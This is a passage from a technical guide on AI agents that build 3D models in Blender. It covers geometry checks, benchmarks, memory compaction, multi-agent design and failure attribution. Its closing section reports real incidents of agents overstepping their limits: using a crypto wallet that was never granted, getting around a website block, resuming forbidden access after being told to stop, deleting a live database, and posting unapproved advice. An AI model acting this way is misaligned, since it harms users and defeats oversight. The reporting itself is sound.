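box("leg_3", (0.06, 0.06, 0.70), (-0.36, -0.36, 0.35))
box("leg_4", (0.06, 0.06, 0.68), (-0.36,  0.36, 0.34))
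```

Each line gives a part's name, its size and the position of its centre. If Blender reports an error, the agent repairs the code as it would any other program. This script runs without errors, so the agent renders the table from a camera 30° above the horizontal and inspects the image. It shows a top and four legs, and nothing looks wrong.

The fourth leg is 20 mm too short. The tabletop extends 60 mm beyond the legs, so from that camera angle it hides roughly the top 35 mm of each leg, including the gap. The agent could render the table from below, but it can also measure the gap directly:

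```python
bpy.context.view_layer.update()

def z_range(name):
    obj = bpy.data.objects[name]
    zs = [(obj.matrix_world @ v.co).z for v in obj.data.vertices]
    return min(zs), max(zs)

underside = z_range("top")[0]
for i in range(1, 5):
    gap = underside - z_range(f"leg_{i}")[1]
    print(f"leg_{i}: gap {gap * 1000:.1f} mm")
```

The check prints a gap of 0.0 mm for three legs and 20.0 mm for `leg_4`. Moving that leg up by 20 mm would close the gap but lift the leg off the floor, so the agent should also check that every leg starts at height zero. A better repair is to calculate the leg height once, as the table's height minus the thickness of the top, and build all four legs in a loop. The agent then renders the table again and repeats both checks.

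Comparing heights is enough to check a table made of boxes. For a lamp with a curved arm, the check has to find the shortest distance between the surfaces of each pair of parts. It can then link any two parts that are less than, for example, 0.1 mm apart and count the groups of linked parts. A lamp that should be in one piece but forms two groups has a floating part. A single group doesn't show that the right parts touch, or that they would hold together. Two boxes with touching faces are still separate solids, and a 3D printer needs them merged into one closed surface.

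A critic that looks only at pictures can miss faults in the geometry. In Gao and Juluri's system, a planner lists the steps, an actor carries them out in Blender, and a critic receives a screenshot and data about the scene. They tested it on a cake, a square dining table and a car, and reported better proportions and materials than a single attempt produced. The test was small and had few human raters. The actor didn't always follow the critic's advice, and quality often levelled off or fell after about three rounds.

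A rule in their prompts that protects the scene can also damage the result. The actor must never delete an object and has to move unwanted ones 1,000 units to the side instead. The screenshot then looks clean, but an exported file could still contain a spare table leg a kilometre away. Comparing the size of the whole scene with the expected size of the object would reveal the leftover part.

### Chamfer distance

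To compare two whole shapes, researchers often sample points from both surfaces and calculate the Chamfer distance. For point sets *P* and *Q*, the version in 3DCodeBench is

CD(*P*, *Q*) = mean over *p* in *P* of min ‖*p* − *q*‖² + mean over *q* in *Q* of min ‖*q* − *p*‖²

where each minimum is the squared distance to the nearest point in the other set.

Take *P* = {(0, 0), (2, 0), (2, 2)} and *Q* = {(0, 0), (2, 1)}. The squared distances from the points of *P* to their nearest neighbours in *Q* are 0, 1 and 1, with a mean of 2/3. From *Q* to *P* they are 0 and 1, with a mean of 1/2. The Chamfer distance is therefore 2/3 + 1/2 = 7/6, or about 1.17.

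Both directions are necessary. If *Q* contained only (0, 0), the mean from *Q* to *P* would be zero, even though two of the three points in *P* are missing. The mean from *P* to *Q* would be (0 + 4 + 8)/3 = 4, which reflects the missing points.

3DCodeBench compares two shapes using 8,192 points from each. It centres the shapes, scales them to the same size and keeps the best match from four rotations. A perfect copy of a 900 mm wide table therefore gets the same score if it is only 90 mm wide, so the measure does not test absolute size.

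A small gap also barely changes the Chamfer distance. By a rough calculation, the short leg on the table above adds less than 0.000001 to the score. Two random samples from the same correct table would differ by about 0.0003, so the error can't be distinguished from sampling noise. The metric is useful for comparing overall shape across hundreds of objects, but the agent still needs the gap check.

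### 3DCodeBench

In June 2026, researchers from Google and the University of Southern California published 3DCodeBench, a test of how well AI models write Blender scripts. It covers 212 categories of objects, including birds, crabs, trees, furniture and bathroom sinks, taken from Infinigen, a collection of hand-written procedural generators. The reference scripts have a median length of 387 lines, much longer than a script for a table made of boxes. A model receives a written description or four pictures of an object and must write a complete script for Blender 5.0.

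A script passes the first test, executability, if it runs and produces at least one mesh within 240 seconds. Four automatic measures then compare the result with the reference object. Three of them use neural networks. SigLIP-2 and DINOv3 compare rendered views, and Uni3D compares 3D shapes. The fourth is Chamfer distance.

People also compared pairs of untextured grey 3D models, which they could rotate and enlarge, without knowing which language model had made each one. About 3,100 votes produced an Elo rating for each of 12 language models. If two language models have ratings *A* and *B*, the first should win a comparison with probability 1/(1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400)).

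| Model | Scripts that ran at the first attempt | After retries | Elo from human votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 90.6% | 100% | 1,163 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.8% | 99.3% | 1,147 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 47.9% | 94.6% | 1,119 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.6% | 100% | 1,074 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.7% | 93.6% | 1,039 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.4% | 99.3% | 1,015 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.0% | 100% | 1,006 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 55.4% | 97.6% | 952 |
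| GPT-5.4 mini | 73.1% | 99.5% | 951 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58.0% | 92.9% | 877 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 53.5% | 92.7% | 859 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.2% | Not given | 799 |

GPT-5.5's 16-point lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro corresponds to winning about 52% of comparisons, close to a tie. Voters saw only objects from scripts that ran, so the ratings don't measure reliability. Gemini 3.5 Flash ranks third even though more than half its scripts failed at first, and Claude Opus 4.7, which had the most reliable scripts, ranks seventh. For an agent that can retry, the human votes probably matter more than the first column.

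About 90% of the first-attempt failures came from mismatches with Blender's programming interface. Blender 5.0 had renamed or removed functions and settings that the models had learned from older code. Gao and colleagues left two other models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 Nano, out of the main results because fewer than 10% of their scripts ran on the text task, mostly because of the same mismatches.

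Retries raised the share of scripts that ran from about 70% to about 97%. Gao and colleagues give separate counts for nine of the models. Fresh attempts without the error message succeeded for 549 of 1,043 failed scripts, and attempts with the message then succeeded for 393 of the remaining 494. The message clearly helps, but comparing these results with a single attempt exaggerates its effect, because many scripts succeed on a retry without it.

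Extra turns improved the shapes much less. Gao and colleagues also ran some of the models inside full coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, with 10 to 15 minutes per object. Nearly every script ran, but on objects where both methods succeeded, the results were no closer to the reference than those from a single prompt. This may be because the agents were instructed to continue until the script ran and produced a mesh, with no requirement that the mesh resemble the object.

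In another experiment, some of the models looked at renders of their own work and could revise it. Scores rose slightly for objects built from text, but for objects built from pictures, scores fell for four of the five models. The measure may account for some of those drops, since Gao and colleagues found several revisions that looked better but scored lower.

Another experiment first turned the description into a generated photograph. Scores fell for five of six models when they were given only the photograph, but rose slightly for four of the six when they were given both the photograph and the description. An agent that uses a picture as an intermediate step should therefore also keep the original description.

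Scripts that ran successfully still produced disconnected fragments and floating parts, and Gao and colleagues call physical plausibility the main bottleneck at that stage. None of their automatic measures counts loose parts. They report a very strong correlation (0.96) between the SigLIP-2 scores and the human ratings, and suggest that such measures can replace human judgement. But they calculated the correlation from averages for 12 models, so it doesn't show that the score can be used to pick the better of two lamps or to detect an unattached shade.

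### Retrieved examples and training

If most failures come from outdated knowledge of Blender, showing the model working code should help. *BlenderRAG* (Rondelli, Pivi and Gabbrielli, 2026) collects 500 expert-checked scripts for 50 kinds of object. For each request, its system finds the three examples with the most similar descriptions and adds their code to the prompt.

Across four models, the share of scripts that ran rose from 40.8% to 70.0%, and a measure of how well the picture matched the request rose from 0.41 to 0.77. That measure compares a picture with a sentence, so it is a weak check on dimensions. The test had only 30 prompts, so GPT-5's rise from 56.6% to 66.7% amounts to three more working scripts, though the other three models gained more. This method needs no training and could be combined with retries, but someone has to update the examples when Blender changes.

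*BlenderFORGE* (November 2026) describes how to train a model inside Blender to edit existing scenes, rather than build objects from scratch. The tasks are to move objects, adjust sliders that deform a shape, and change the lighting and materials. Software creates each task by altering a finished scene in two ways, one for the start and one for the goal. The exact changes that turn the start into the goal can be worked out from these alterations, so nobody has to label them.

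The training has two main stages. The model first learns from successful runs by GPT-5.2, mixed with general examples of coding and tool use. Reinforcement learning then lets it edit scenes itself in a Blender sandbox, which measures the result. If *D*₀ is the difference between the start and the goal, and *D*₁ is the difference that remains after the edit, progress is

(*D*₀ − *D*₁)/*D*₀

with negative values counted as zero. An edit that reduces the difference from 0.40 to 0.10 scores 0.75. A small bonus for any valid edit gives the model something to learn from before it can do the task.

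For moved objects, the difference is a version of Chamfer distance, calculated separately for each labelled part and then averaged. A displaced desk lamp would hardly affect an ordinary Chamfer distance, because most points belong to walls and large furniture. Averaging over parts gives the lamp as much weight as a sofa.

After training, Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, removed at least half the difference in 40.0% of placement tasks, up from 3.0%. GPT-5.2 did so in 62.8%. The trained model removed at least 90% of the difference in only 15.5% of tasks and GPT-5.2 in 27.1%, so precise placement remained difficult even for the best model in the test. On BlenderGym, a separate test of scene editing, the trained model's success rate at the easier threshold rose from 20% to 36%, which suggests that its improvement was not limited to its training scenes.

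The order of training also mattered. In tests on another small model, reinforcement learning alone raised placement success at the easier threshold from 1.5% to only 8.5%, while the full procedure reached 36.0%. The approach suits tasks where software can measure the goal, unlike a request for "a friendlier lamp", which provides no *D*₀.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) designed *EZBlender* to make editing faster. Its planner passes changes to shape, materials and lighting to separate sub-agents, each of which can call a repair agent when its code fails. They report that it responds up to about seven times as fast as an earlier agent, with similar quality overall but weaker results on lighting.

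### Models of real rooms

A web shop can use a lamp model that only looks right. A factory needs the hole in the base to fit the stem. It also needs to know the units, because STL, a common mesh format for 3D printing, doesn't store them, and a program may read 450 mm as 450 inches. In a physics simulation, a table leg that doesn't touch the top falls over. A builder needs to know where the pipes above a ceiling actually are.

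Wang and García de Soto tested this last kind of accuracy in *Agent2BIM* (November 2026). They gave GPT-6 Astra recordings of two real spaces and asked it to model them in Blender. One was a laboratory of about 10 × 8 metres with 103 components, such as walls, chairs, monitors and sockets. The other was a garage ceiling with 107 sections of pipe, sprinklers, cable trays and fittings. They then compared each component with a reference model they had checked against a laser scan.

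| Input | Laboratory components found, of 103 | Within 20 cm of the right place, of 102 | Median position error | Ceiling components found, of 107 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360° photographs and one known length | 100 | 9 | 61.1 cm | 12 |
| Phone video and one known length | 98 | 39 | 25.5 cm | 46 |
| Phone scan with depth sensor | 103 | 88 | 8.8 cm | 91 |
| Laser scan without photographs | 87 | 76 | 4.8 cm | 80 |

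(The position figures are for the laboratory and leave out the floor.)

From five photographs of the laboratory, the agent identified nearly everything and produced a convincing model of the room, but it placed only nine components within 20 cm of their real positions. The user had supplied the approximate width of a door, which sets the scale at the door but doesn't determine the layout. The modelled room was 9.60 metres long and the reference was 10.15 metres, so this error alone could put an object at the far end half a metre out of place.

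The laser scan had the opposite weakness. It placed components accurately but missed 7 of the 16 monitors and 4 of the 6 wall sockets, because dark screens return few laser points and a socket is almost flush with the wall. The phone scan recorded photographs and depth, and took two to three minutes, compared with 20 to 30 for the laser scan. Combining the laser scan with photographs gave the lowest errors, but Wang and García de Soto had developed their reference from that output, so its measured errors are biased low.

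An existing model of a space can help or mislead an agent. In the garage ceiling video, the agent found 83 components when it also had a model of the surrounding walls, compared with 46 without it. For the laboratory, the existing model had roughly correct walls but badly placed furniture. With the video alone, 39 components were within 20 cm. Adding the model reduced this to 30, because the agent relied on the model where the video was better evidence. Users should tell an agent which parts of an existing model they trust.

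The study has only one run for each input and space, so small differences between rows may be chance. In the laboratory, the reference lay a median of 3.8 cm from the scanned points, partly because the scanner couldn't see hidden surfaces, so a difference of a few centimetres there means little. The gap between 9 and 88 components is too large to be explained by either problem.

A dimension is suspect if the agent can't trace it to a measurement. In the laboratory run from photographs, the agent stated in its summary that its positions were unverified estimates, but a user who looked only at the convincing render would have missed this. A user can easily check the scale by measuring two lengths and giving the agent only one. If the door width sets the scale, the user can compare the length of the room in the finished model with the measured length, which here would have revealed an error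 of 55 cm. This check catches a wrong scale but not a single misplaced socket, so someone has to measure the socket's position if it matters.

### When an agent needs 3D

Most agents never need to model in 3D. For example, the lamp company's product sheet needs a photograph, and a drawing that shows the lamp's height and width can be two-dimensional.

A 3D model is worth making when customers want to turn a lamp around on a web page, when a company needs many consistent views of the same object, or when someone will build the object or test how it fits and moves. Freelance 3D projects often combine several of these needs. A neural generator is a reasonable choice for a background object that nobody will measure. If dimensions matter, the agent should write a script or use CAD software, take every number from a drawing or a measurement, and check the finished geometry against those numbers.

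If the lamp's manufacturer already has a CAD file, the agent should convert that file for the web page. Rebuilding the lamp from photographs would take longer and lose the exact dimensions.

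## Combining the parts over a long task

Suppose the lamp company asks an agent to design a desk lamp that customers put together at home. It wants a written brief, a 3D model, pictures for the web shop and a printed instruction sheet. The lamp can be at most 450 mm tall, and no part can be longer than 300 mm, so that the parts fit in the shipping box. The agent must not change the shade, since the company has already ordered 200 shades.

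The outputs can each look fine but be useless together if they don't match. For example, a well-laid-out instruction sheet doesn't help the customer if it shows the stem as one piece but the stem in the box comes in two.

### From the brief to the instruction sheet

The agent can work in this order:

| Step | What the agent reads | What it produces | Check before the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
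| Brief | The request and the supplier's drawing of the shade | A numbered list of requirements | The user confirms the list |
| Dimensions | The brief and the drawing | One file of dimensions and part counts | A program compares the values with the limits in the brief |
| 3D model | The dimensions file | A script, and a scene with one named object per part | A program measures each part and looks for gaps |
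| Renders | The scene | Views for the web shop and for each assembly step | The agent checks that each view shows the right parts |
| Instruction sheet | The dimensions file, the part names and the renders | A PDF | A program compares every number and part count with the file |

This order puts quick checks before slow work. Comparing a few numbers with the brief takes a moment, but changing the stem after rendering means redoing the renders, and probably the sheet too.

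The steps should pass files to one another rather than descriptions. Given only a phrase like "a slim stem on a round base", the agent would have to make up the dimensions in the next step. The instruction sheet takes its pictures from the renders and its numbers from the dimensions file.

Consistent part names also help. Gao and Juluri instructed their Blender agents to name each object after its role, such as "Left_Wheel", and to modify existing objects in later rounds instead of recreating them. If the script, the assembly views and the parts list use the same names, such as `stem_lower`, a program can check that the same parts appear in all three.

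### One file for the dimensions

The dimensions file could start like this:

```json
{
  "base_diameter_mm": 180,
  "base_thickness_mm": 12,
  "stem_length_mm": 420,
  "stem_pieces": 1,
  "shade_diameter_mm": 160,
  "shade_hole_mm": 10
}
```

The modelling script reads these values from the file instead of containing its own. A program fills in the instruction sheet from a template that has a placeholder for each number. Each time, it calculates the lamp's total height, 432 mm, by adding the base thickness and the stem length. If the file also stored the total, someone could change the stem length and forget to update the total.

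Without such a file, every output holds its own copy of the numbers, and any two copies could contradict each other. Checking five outputs then takes ten comparisons, or *k*(*k* − 1)/2 for *k* outputs. With the file, five comparisons are enough, because each output is checked only against the file.

Outputs can still contradict each other if the agent updates only some of them. Suppose the user asks for a 400 mm stem, and the agent rebuilds the model but keeps the old renders. The harness can catch this if each output includes a fingerprint of the dimensions file, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Before delivery, the harness compares the fingerprints and rejects any output made from an older version of the file. It is better still to have a single command that rebuilds every output after each change.

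Fingerprints don't catch mistakes in text that the model wrote freely. The web shop description could still mention the "one-piece stem" after the stem has become two pieces, even if the agent generated it from the latest file. A person or another model has to check such text against the parts list.

### Planning ahead and replanning

Qi and colleagues divide planning methods into decomposition, which breaks a goal into smaller tasks, and search, which explores alternatives before choosing one. The table of steps above is a decomposition. Search is more useful for a decision with a few clear options, such as whether to split the stem or order a longer box.

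A plan made in advance lets the user object before the agent has done much work, and it shows which steps depend on which. But it rests on guesses, and Sander and colleagues note that agents' plans may be infeasible or inefficient. In this job, the first plan assumes a one-piece 420 mm stem, which fails the check against the brief because no part can exceed 300 mm. The agent can split the stem into two 210 mm pieces, which adds a joint to the model, a view to the renders and a step to the instructions.

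At the other extreme, the agent can choose its next step after every result, as in ReAct. This lets it adapt quickly, but it may keep improving the joint and never get to the instruction sheet. Gao and Juluri's system works between these extremes. Its planner keeps a to-do list that all the agents can see. It adds, changes or removes steps after each result and each comment from the critic.

For a job like this one, it seems sensible to keep the plan until a result contradicts one of its assumptions, and then revise only the steps that depend on that assumption. The plan therefore has to state its assumptions. For example, "build the stem" should be written as "build the stem in one piece, assuming it fits the box", so that the agent knows to compare the stem with the box.

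The company's next lamp will need much the same steps, so the agent could save the plan as a template. Yang and colleagues list a method that stores plan templates and looks for a match when a new task arrives. Reusing a template saves planning effort, but it also keeps the old plan's assumptions.

### How an agent remembers earlier work

This job could take hundreds of turns, and the early ones contain the user's requirements. An agent can keep information in four places: the context window, a summary, its own notes and a searchable record of the whole run.

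Text in the context window is exact, and the model can use it without looking anything up. However, *Slipstream* (2026) notes that accuracy falls as the context grows, even when all the relevant information is still there, and cites reported losses of between 13.9% and 85%. A larger window alone is therefore not enough for long tasks.

Replacing a nearly full context with a summary is called compaction. In the version that *CompactionRL* (2026) describes, the model writes the summary and the harness also keeps the last few turns. The next compaction summarises the summary. If *H*ₜ is the history since the last compaction and *M*ₜ₋₁ is the previous summary, the new summary is

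*M*ₜ = *C*(*M*ₜ₋₁, *H*ₜ)

where *C* is the model's summarising step. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) points out that *M*ₜ is then the agent's only record of *H*ₜ, as well as the input for the next summary. If the third summary omits the rule about the shade, the fourth can't restore it unless the agent comes across the rule again.

Notes are files that the agent writes for later use, for example "8 mm stem tried, joint too weak". They survive compaction, and a person can read and correct them. They can become outdated, so a note about the stem should refer to the dimensions file instead of repeating the length.

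With search, the harness saves the full record of the run and the agent looks up what it needs. This recovers the exact words, but only if the agent searches for them, and an agent that has forgotten the rule about the shade has no reason to do so.

### Requirements lost in summaries

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues measured what summaries leave out. In one of their tests, ProgramBench, an agent has to rebuild a command-line program from a working copy and its documentation. The first message forbids copying the original program or using the internet, and requires an original implementation.

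On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth, even though the instructions for writing the summary explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 only 0.51. These wide differences between models probably explain why the average loss slows down after the first summary. If every summary lost 31% of the remaining rules, as the first one did, only about 3% would survive ten summaries, but about 36% did.

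The loss barely showed in the scores. For Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, changing when compaction started made no measurable difference to task performance. Salle and colleagues explain that agents in these tests can recover most of what they need by reading their own files, which hold the work done so far but not the rules. Some agents broke the rules, but they started doing so before the first compaction, so the missing rules don't explain why they started.

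Salle and colleagues found the same pattern in 44 real coding sessions between people and agents. They extracted 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction. The next summary omitted 19% of them, or 24.5% according to a second model used as a judge. It omitted 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of the statements about what to leave alone. "Don't change the shade" is a statement of the last kind. An agent that loses it might shrink the shade to fit the box, and the finished 3D model would not look wrong.

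The harness can check for this by comparing each summary with the numbered list of requirements. A simpler remedy is to copy the whole list word for word into every new context, so that the agent doesn't rely on the summary for its requirements. The harness also has to recognise any requirement the user states later and add it to the list. Even with the full list in its context, the agent can break a requirement.

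### Notes across context windows in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI introduced another approach with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to the announcement, details can disappear with each compaction, such as the reason an attempted repair didn't work or the way one part of a program behaves. When Astra runs in Codex, it can write notes that stay available after a context window fills up, so it doesn't have to keep squeezing the whole history into a single summary. It can also look through earlier windows for a requirement or test result that it never wrote down. The feature was experimental at launch and users had to switch it on, but OpenAI planned to make it the default for Astra within weeks.

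In the lamp job, Astra might note that it rejected the 8 mm stem because the joint was too weak. If the user asks two context windows later for a slimmer lamp, Astra can read the note instead of building the same weak joint again. It can also search for the original measurement if needed.

The announcement doesn't report a test of this feature on its own. The closest evidence is from Salle and colleagues, who had the harness save the full history to a file before each compaction and tell the agent where it was. This did no better than ordinary summaries, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on PaperBench, a test of reproducing research papers, fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. But an unorganised file of old messages is harder to use than notes the agent wrote for itself, and the models tested were older. The result is still a reason to test Astra's method before relying on it, particularly for prohibitions,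 because an agent is unlikely to search for one it has forgotten.

An agent can lose track of a requirement even when its context isn't full. OpenAI says that earlier models sometimes treated a message sent during the work as a new goal and lost track of the original request, and that Astra handles these messages better. A user who sends one can still check that the agent remembers the original request by asking it to list the current requirements.

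### One agent or several

A developer can divide the job among several agents instead of compressing one long context. Each agent starts with a short context, and they can all work at the same time. But they may repeat one another's work, and they can share information only through messages.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared one agent with four multi-agent designs. In the independent design, agents work separately and a final step joins their answers. In the centralised design, a lead agent assigns the work and combines the results. In the decentralised design, agents exchange messages directly. The hybrid design adds some direct messages to the centralised one. The experiment covered 260 configurations across six tests and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. All designs had the same tools, instructions and limit on the total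 number of steps.

| Test | One agent | Best multi-agent design | Relative change, best design | Relative change, worst design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (research across web pages) | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | +9.2% | −35% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | +5.6% | −11% |
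| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| PlanCraft (making objects in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | −39.1% | −70.0% |

The average change across all tests and designs was −0.3%, but the results varied widely. In Finance Agent, one agent could study regulatory news while another read company filings and a third assessed operations. In PlanCraft, a single agent made a wall by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting the object. A team assigned one agent to the recipe, one to the inventory and one to the crafting, although only the third was necessary.

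Kim and colleagues found that extra agents tended not to help once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), reports that this threshold correctly predicted the effect of adding agents in 94% of validation configurations on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. It calls the threshold a practical selection rule rather than a universal principle. That seems right, because on WorkBench a single agent scored 62.9% and one team of agents still did better. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and the two validation tests used only 20 tasks per configuration.

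Another reason for caution is that the multi-agent designs needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as one agent for the same performance. The preprint also reports that independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, but that figure is an estimate of extra computation based on their logs. Multi-agent designs failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent.

Some reported gains from using several agents come from the extra computation. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) audited nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which several agents beat a single answer from one model. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the single model could also produce several answers and combine them, for example by a vote. In one of the nine studies, a single run averaged 67.0%. Five agents averaged 74.7% when their initial answers were put to a vote, but only 71.5% after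 they debated, so the debate made the result worse.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) also found that one agent matched or beat several when both had the same budget of reasoning tokens. It offers an explanation from information theory. If *Y* is the right answer, *X* is what the first agent has read and *M* is a message based only on *X*, then

*I*(*Y*; *M*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *X*)

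where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. A message can't reveal more about the answer than its source did, and in practice it often reveals less. But the inequality assumes a perfect reader. A real model may do better with a good half-page message than with 300 pages of source material, which is the main argument for giving subtasks to agents with fresh contexts.

These results mostly come from questions with a checkable answer, so they are only indirect evidence about design work. Still, most of the lamp job resembles PlanCraft, because each step needs the result of the previous one. One agent should probably write the brief, choose the dimensions and build the model. Separate agents could then translate the instruction sheet into six languages in parallel. Each should receive the full list of requirements, not the lead agent's summary of it. Only one agent should be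 able to change the dimensions file, so that agents don't overwrite each other's edits. A separate agent can also act as a critic.

### Finding the first mistake

Suppose the supplier's drawing gives the hole in the shade as 10 mm, but the agent reads it as 16 mm. It enters 16 in the dimensions file and designs a 16 mm fitting for the top of the stem. The model, the renders and the sheet all agree, and every fingerprint matches, but the shade doesn't fit on the lamp. The shared file has spread the error to every output, but it also lets someone correct it in one place.

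Comparing the outputs with each other can't reveal this mistake, so the number has to be checked against something outside the chain. This should happen before the agent builds anything from it. The dimensions file can list a source for each value, such as "supplier's drawing, page 2". A person can then compare the few values that came from outside with their sources, or measure one of the 200 shades. Values the agent chose itself have no source to check, so it should mark them as its own choices.

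If nobody catches the error in time, someone has to work out where it began, a task researchers call failure attribution. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the step to find as the earliest one whose error ultimately causes the run to fail. In this example, that step is reading the drawing, since every later step was correct given the number it received.

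Researchers score attribution by whether a method identifies the right agent and whether it identifies the right step. Finding the agent is much easier. If three agents share a run of 60 steps equally, a random guess finds the right agent one time in three and the right step one time in 60. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that every method it compared was markedly less accurate at finding the step, and that longer logs tend to make the cause harder to identify because more steps separate the error from the failure. An automatic diagnosis such as "the modelling agent caused this" is therefore useful for deciding where to start reading the log, but it isn't enough to justify changing that agent's instructions.

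The test data is also limited. One set that *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) uses contains 184 failed runs, all by systems running GPT-4o, an old model. A failure can also have more than one cause. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore allows a method's answer to include several faulty steps, and grades its explanation and its suggestion of what the agent should have done.

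The search is easier if the harness saves all the files after each step. A person or a program can then test the middle version, discard the half that can't contain the first error, and repeat. Sixty-four versions take about six tests. This works only if a test can recognise the fault and the fault stays in the files once it appears. For the lamp, the test is whether `shade_hole_mm` is 10. After correcting the value, the agent has to rebuild everything made from the file, because fixing only the instruction sheet would leave the wrong fitting in the model.

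## Permissions, and actions nobody asked for

When an agent puts the wrong hole size in a file, someone can correct the file and rebuild the lamp. An agent that can also delete data, send messages or spend money may do harm that correcting a file won't reverse, before anyone looks at its work. This can happen even when nobody has tricked the agent, as in the cases below, where the agents were working for their own users or developers.

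### How an agent exceeds its task

Suppose the lamp company tells its agent to clear out the old product sheets. The agent has to guess what "old" means. If it picks every sheet that nobody has edited this year, it deletes the sheets for some lamps still on sale, and the command still runs without an error. The agent has to make similar guesses about technical commands, such as whether a command affects only a test copy or also the live system.

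An agent can also mistake access for permission. A working password doesn't show that the user wants the agent in that system. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes a June 2026 test in which a model from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol family had to make a payment and used a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers hadn't given it. In its written reasoning, the model considered whether it had permission, then concluded that it could use the wallet because the details were public and the money was "effectively abandoned".

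Other agents keep pursuing a goal after something has blocked it. An agent that writes code has to get past error messages, and a refusal reaches the model in the same way, as text returned by a tool. In another OpenAI case that Forlini describes, a government website blocked an agent's request for hospital data, but the agent got around the block and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed records. A direct order may not stop an agent either. According to Playtech's *OpenAI publică noi incidente cu AI care a încercat să ocolească regulile*, an OpenAI researcher told an agent to stop trying to access another team's work and to solve a mathematical problem locally. The agent confirmed the instruction but later resumed its attempts.

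Finally, an agent can act on an approval that covers more than the user realised. Someone who lets an agent "handle" a sale may expect it to haggle over the price, without thinking that it might also give their address to a stranger.

### The PocketOS database

PocketOS makes software for car rental firms. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, a coding agent, with Claude Opus 4.6. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* reports that, according to Crane, the agent was doing routine work in a test environment when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The volume held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds, and the backups seemed to be gone too.

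Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent had found an access token on the user's machine that gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway also offered tokens limited to a single project or environment, but Abdelwahab admits that the process for creating a token didn't make this choice obvious. As a safeguard, Railway already delayed deletions made in its dashboard by 48 hours, but it immediately carried out deletions that programs requested through its programming interface.

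The deletion also affected the car rental firms that depend on PocketOS, but Railway recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware reported. The backups still existed, although they had looked unavailable after the deletion. Railway (2026) then extended the 48-hour delay to its programming interface.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment and hadn't checked. People have widely quoted this "confession", but it is weak evidence of what caused the command, because a model generates such a reply afterwards, like any other text. Darren Guccione, who runs the security company Keeper Security, told ITPro that the incident was a failure of access control. That seems right, because a token limited to the test environment would have prevented the deletion, whatever led the model to attempt it.

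### Wrong advice at Meta

In March 2026, an engineer at Meta asked an in-house agent to analyse a technical question a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval. The answer was wrong, and another employee followed it. For almost two hours, engineers could see sensitive company and user data they were not authorised to see. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating, according to Futurism, a technology news site that drew on reports in The Information and The Verge.

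Meta said that nobody had mishandled user data. It added that the agent had only answered a question, that a disclaimer identified it as a bot, and that the engineer who took its advice could have checked it first.

A person made the harmful change, but the first engineer would have had a chance to catch the mistake if the agent had waited for approval, and the disclaimer evidently didn't prompt the second engineer to check. An agent without access to a sensitive system can still do damage through people who have it. The simplest remedy is to let such an agent save drafts but not post them, so that the engineer reads each draft and posts it under their own name.

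### A sale under an "Always" permission

Meta launched Muse, a consumer agent, in September 2026. Matt Robb, a technology reviewer, let it manage the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. It negotiated with a buyer, accepted an offer, gave out Robb's address and arranged a pickup for that evening. NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* reconstructs the rest from Robb's screenshots. The buyer arrived at about 9:15 pm and waited. At 9:27 an automatic reply told him "Yep I'm here!", although Robb wasn't available. He left at 9:38 and gave Robb a bad rating.

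At first it was unclear whether Muse had gone beyond its permissions, as Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, noted. Mint later reported that Robb had chosen "Always" when Muse asked for permission, and had expected it to go on asking before it accepted offers. Meta said that Muse hadn't breached any privacy control and promised a clearer prompt. (The reports disagree about the price. NDTV Profit describes a CA$15 listing and Mint a $600 offer. Mint also mentions an error in how the price was displayed, which may be the reason.)

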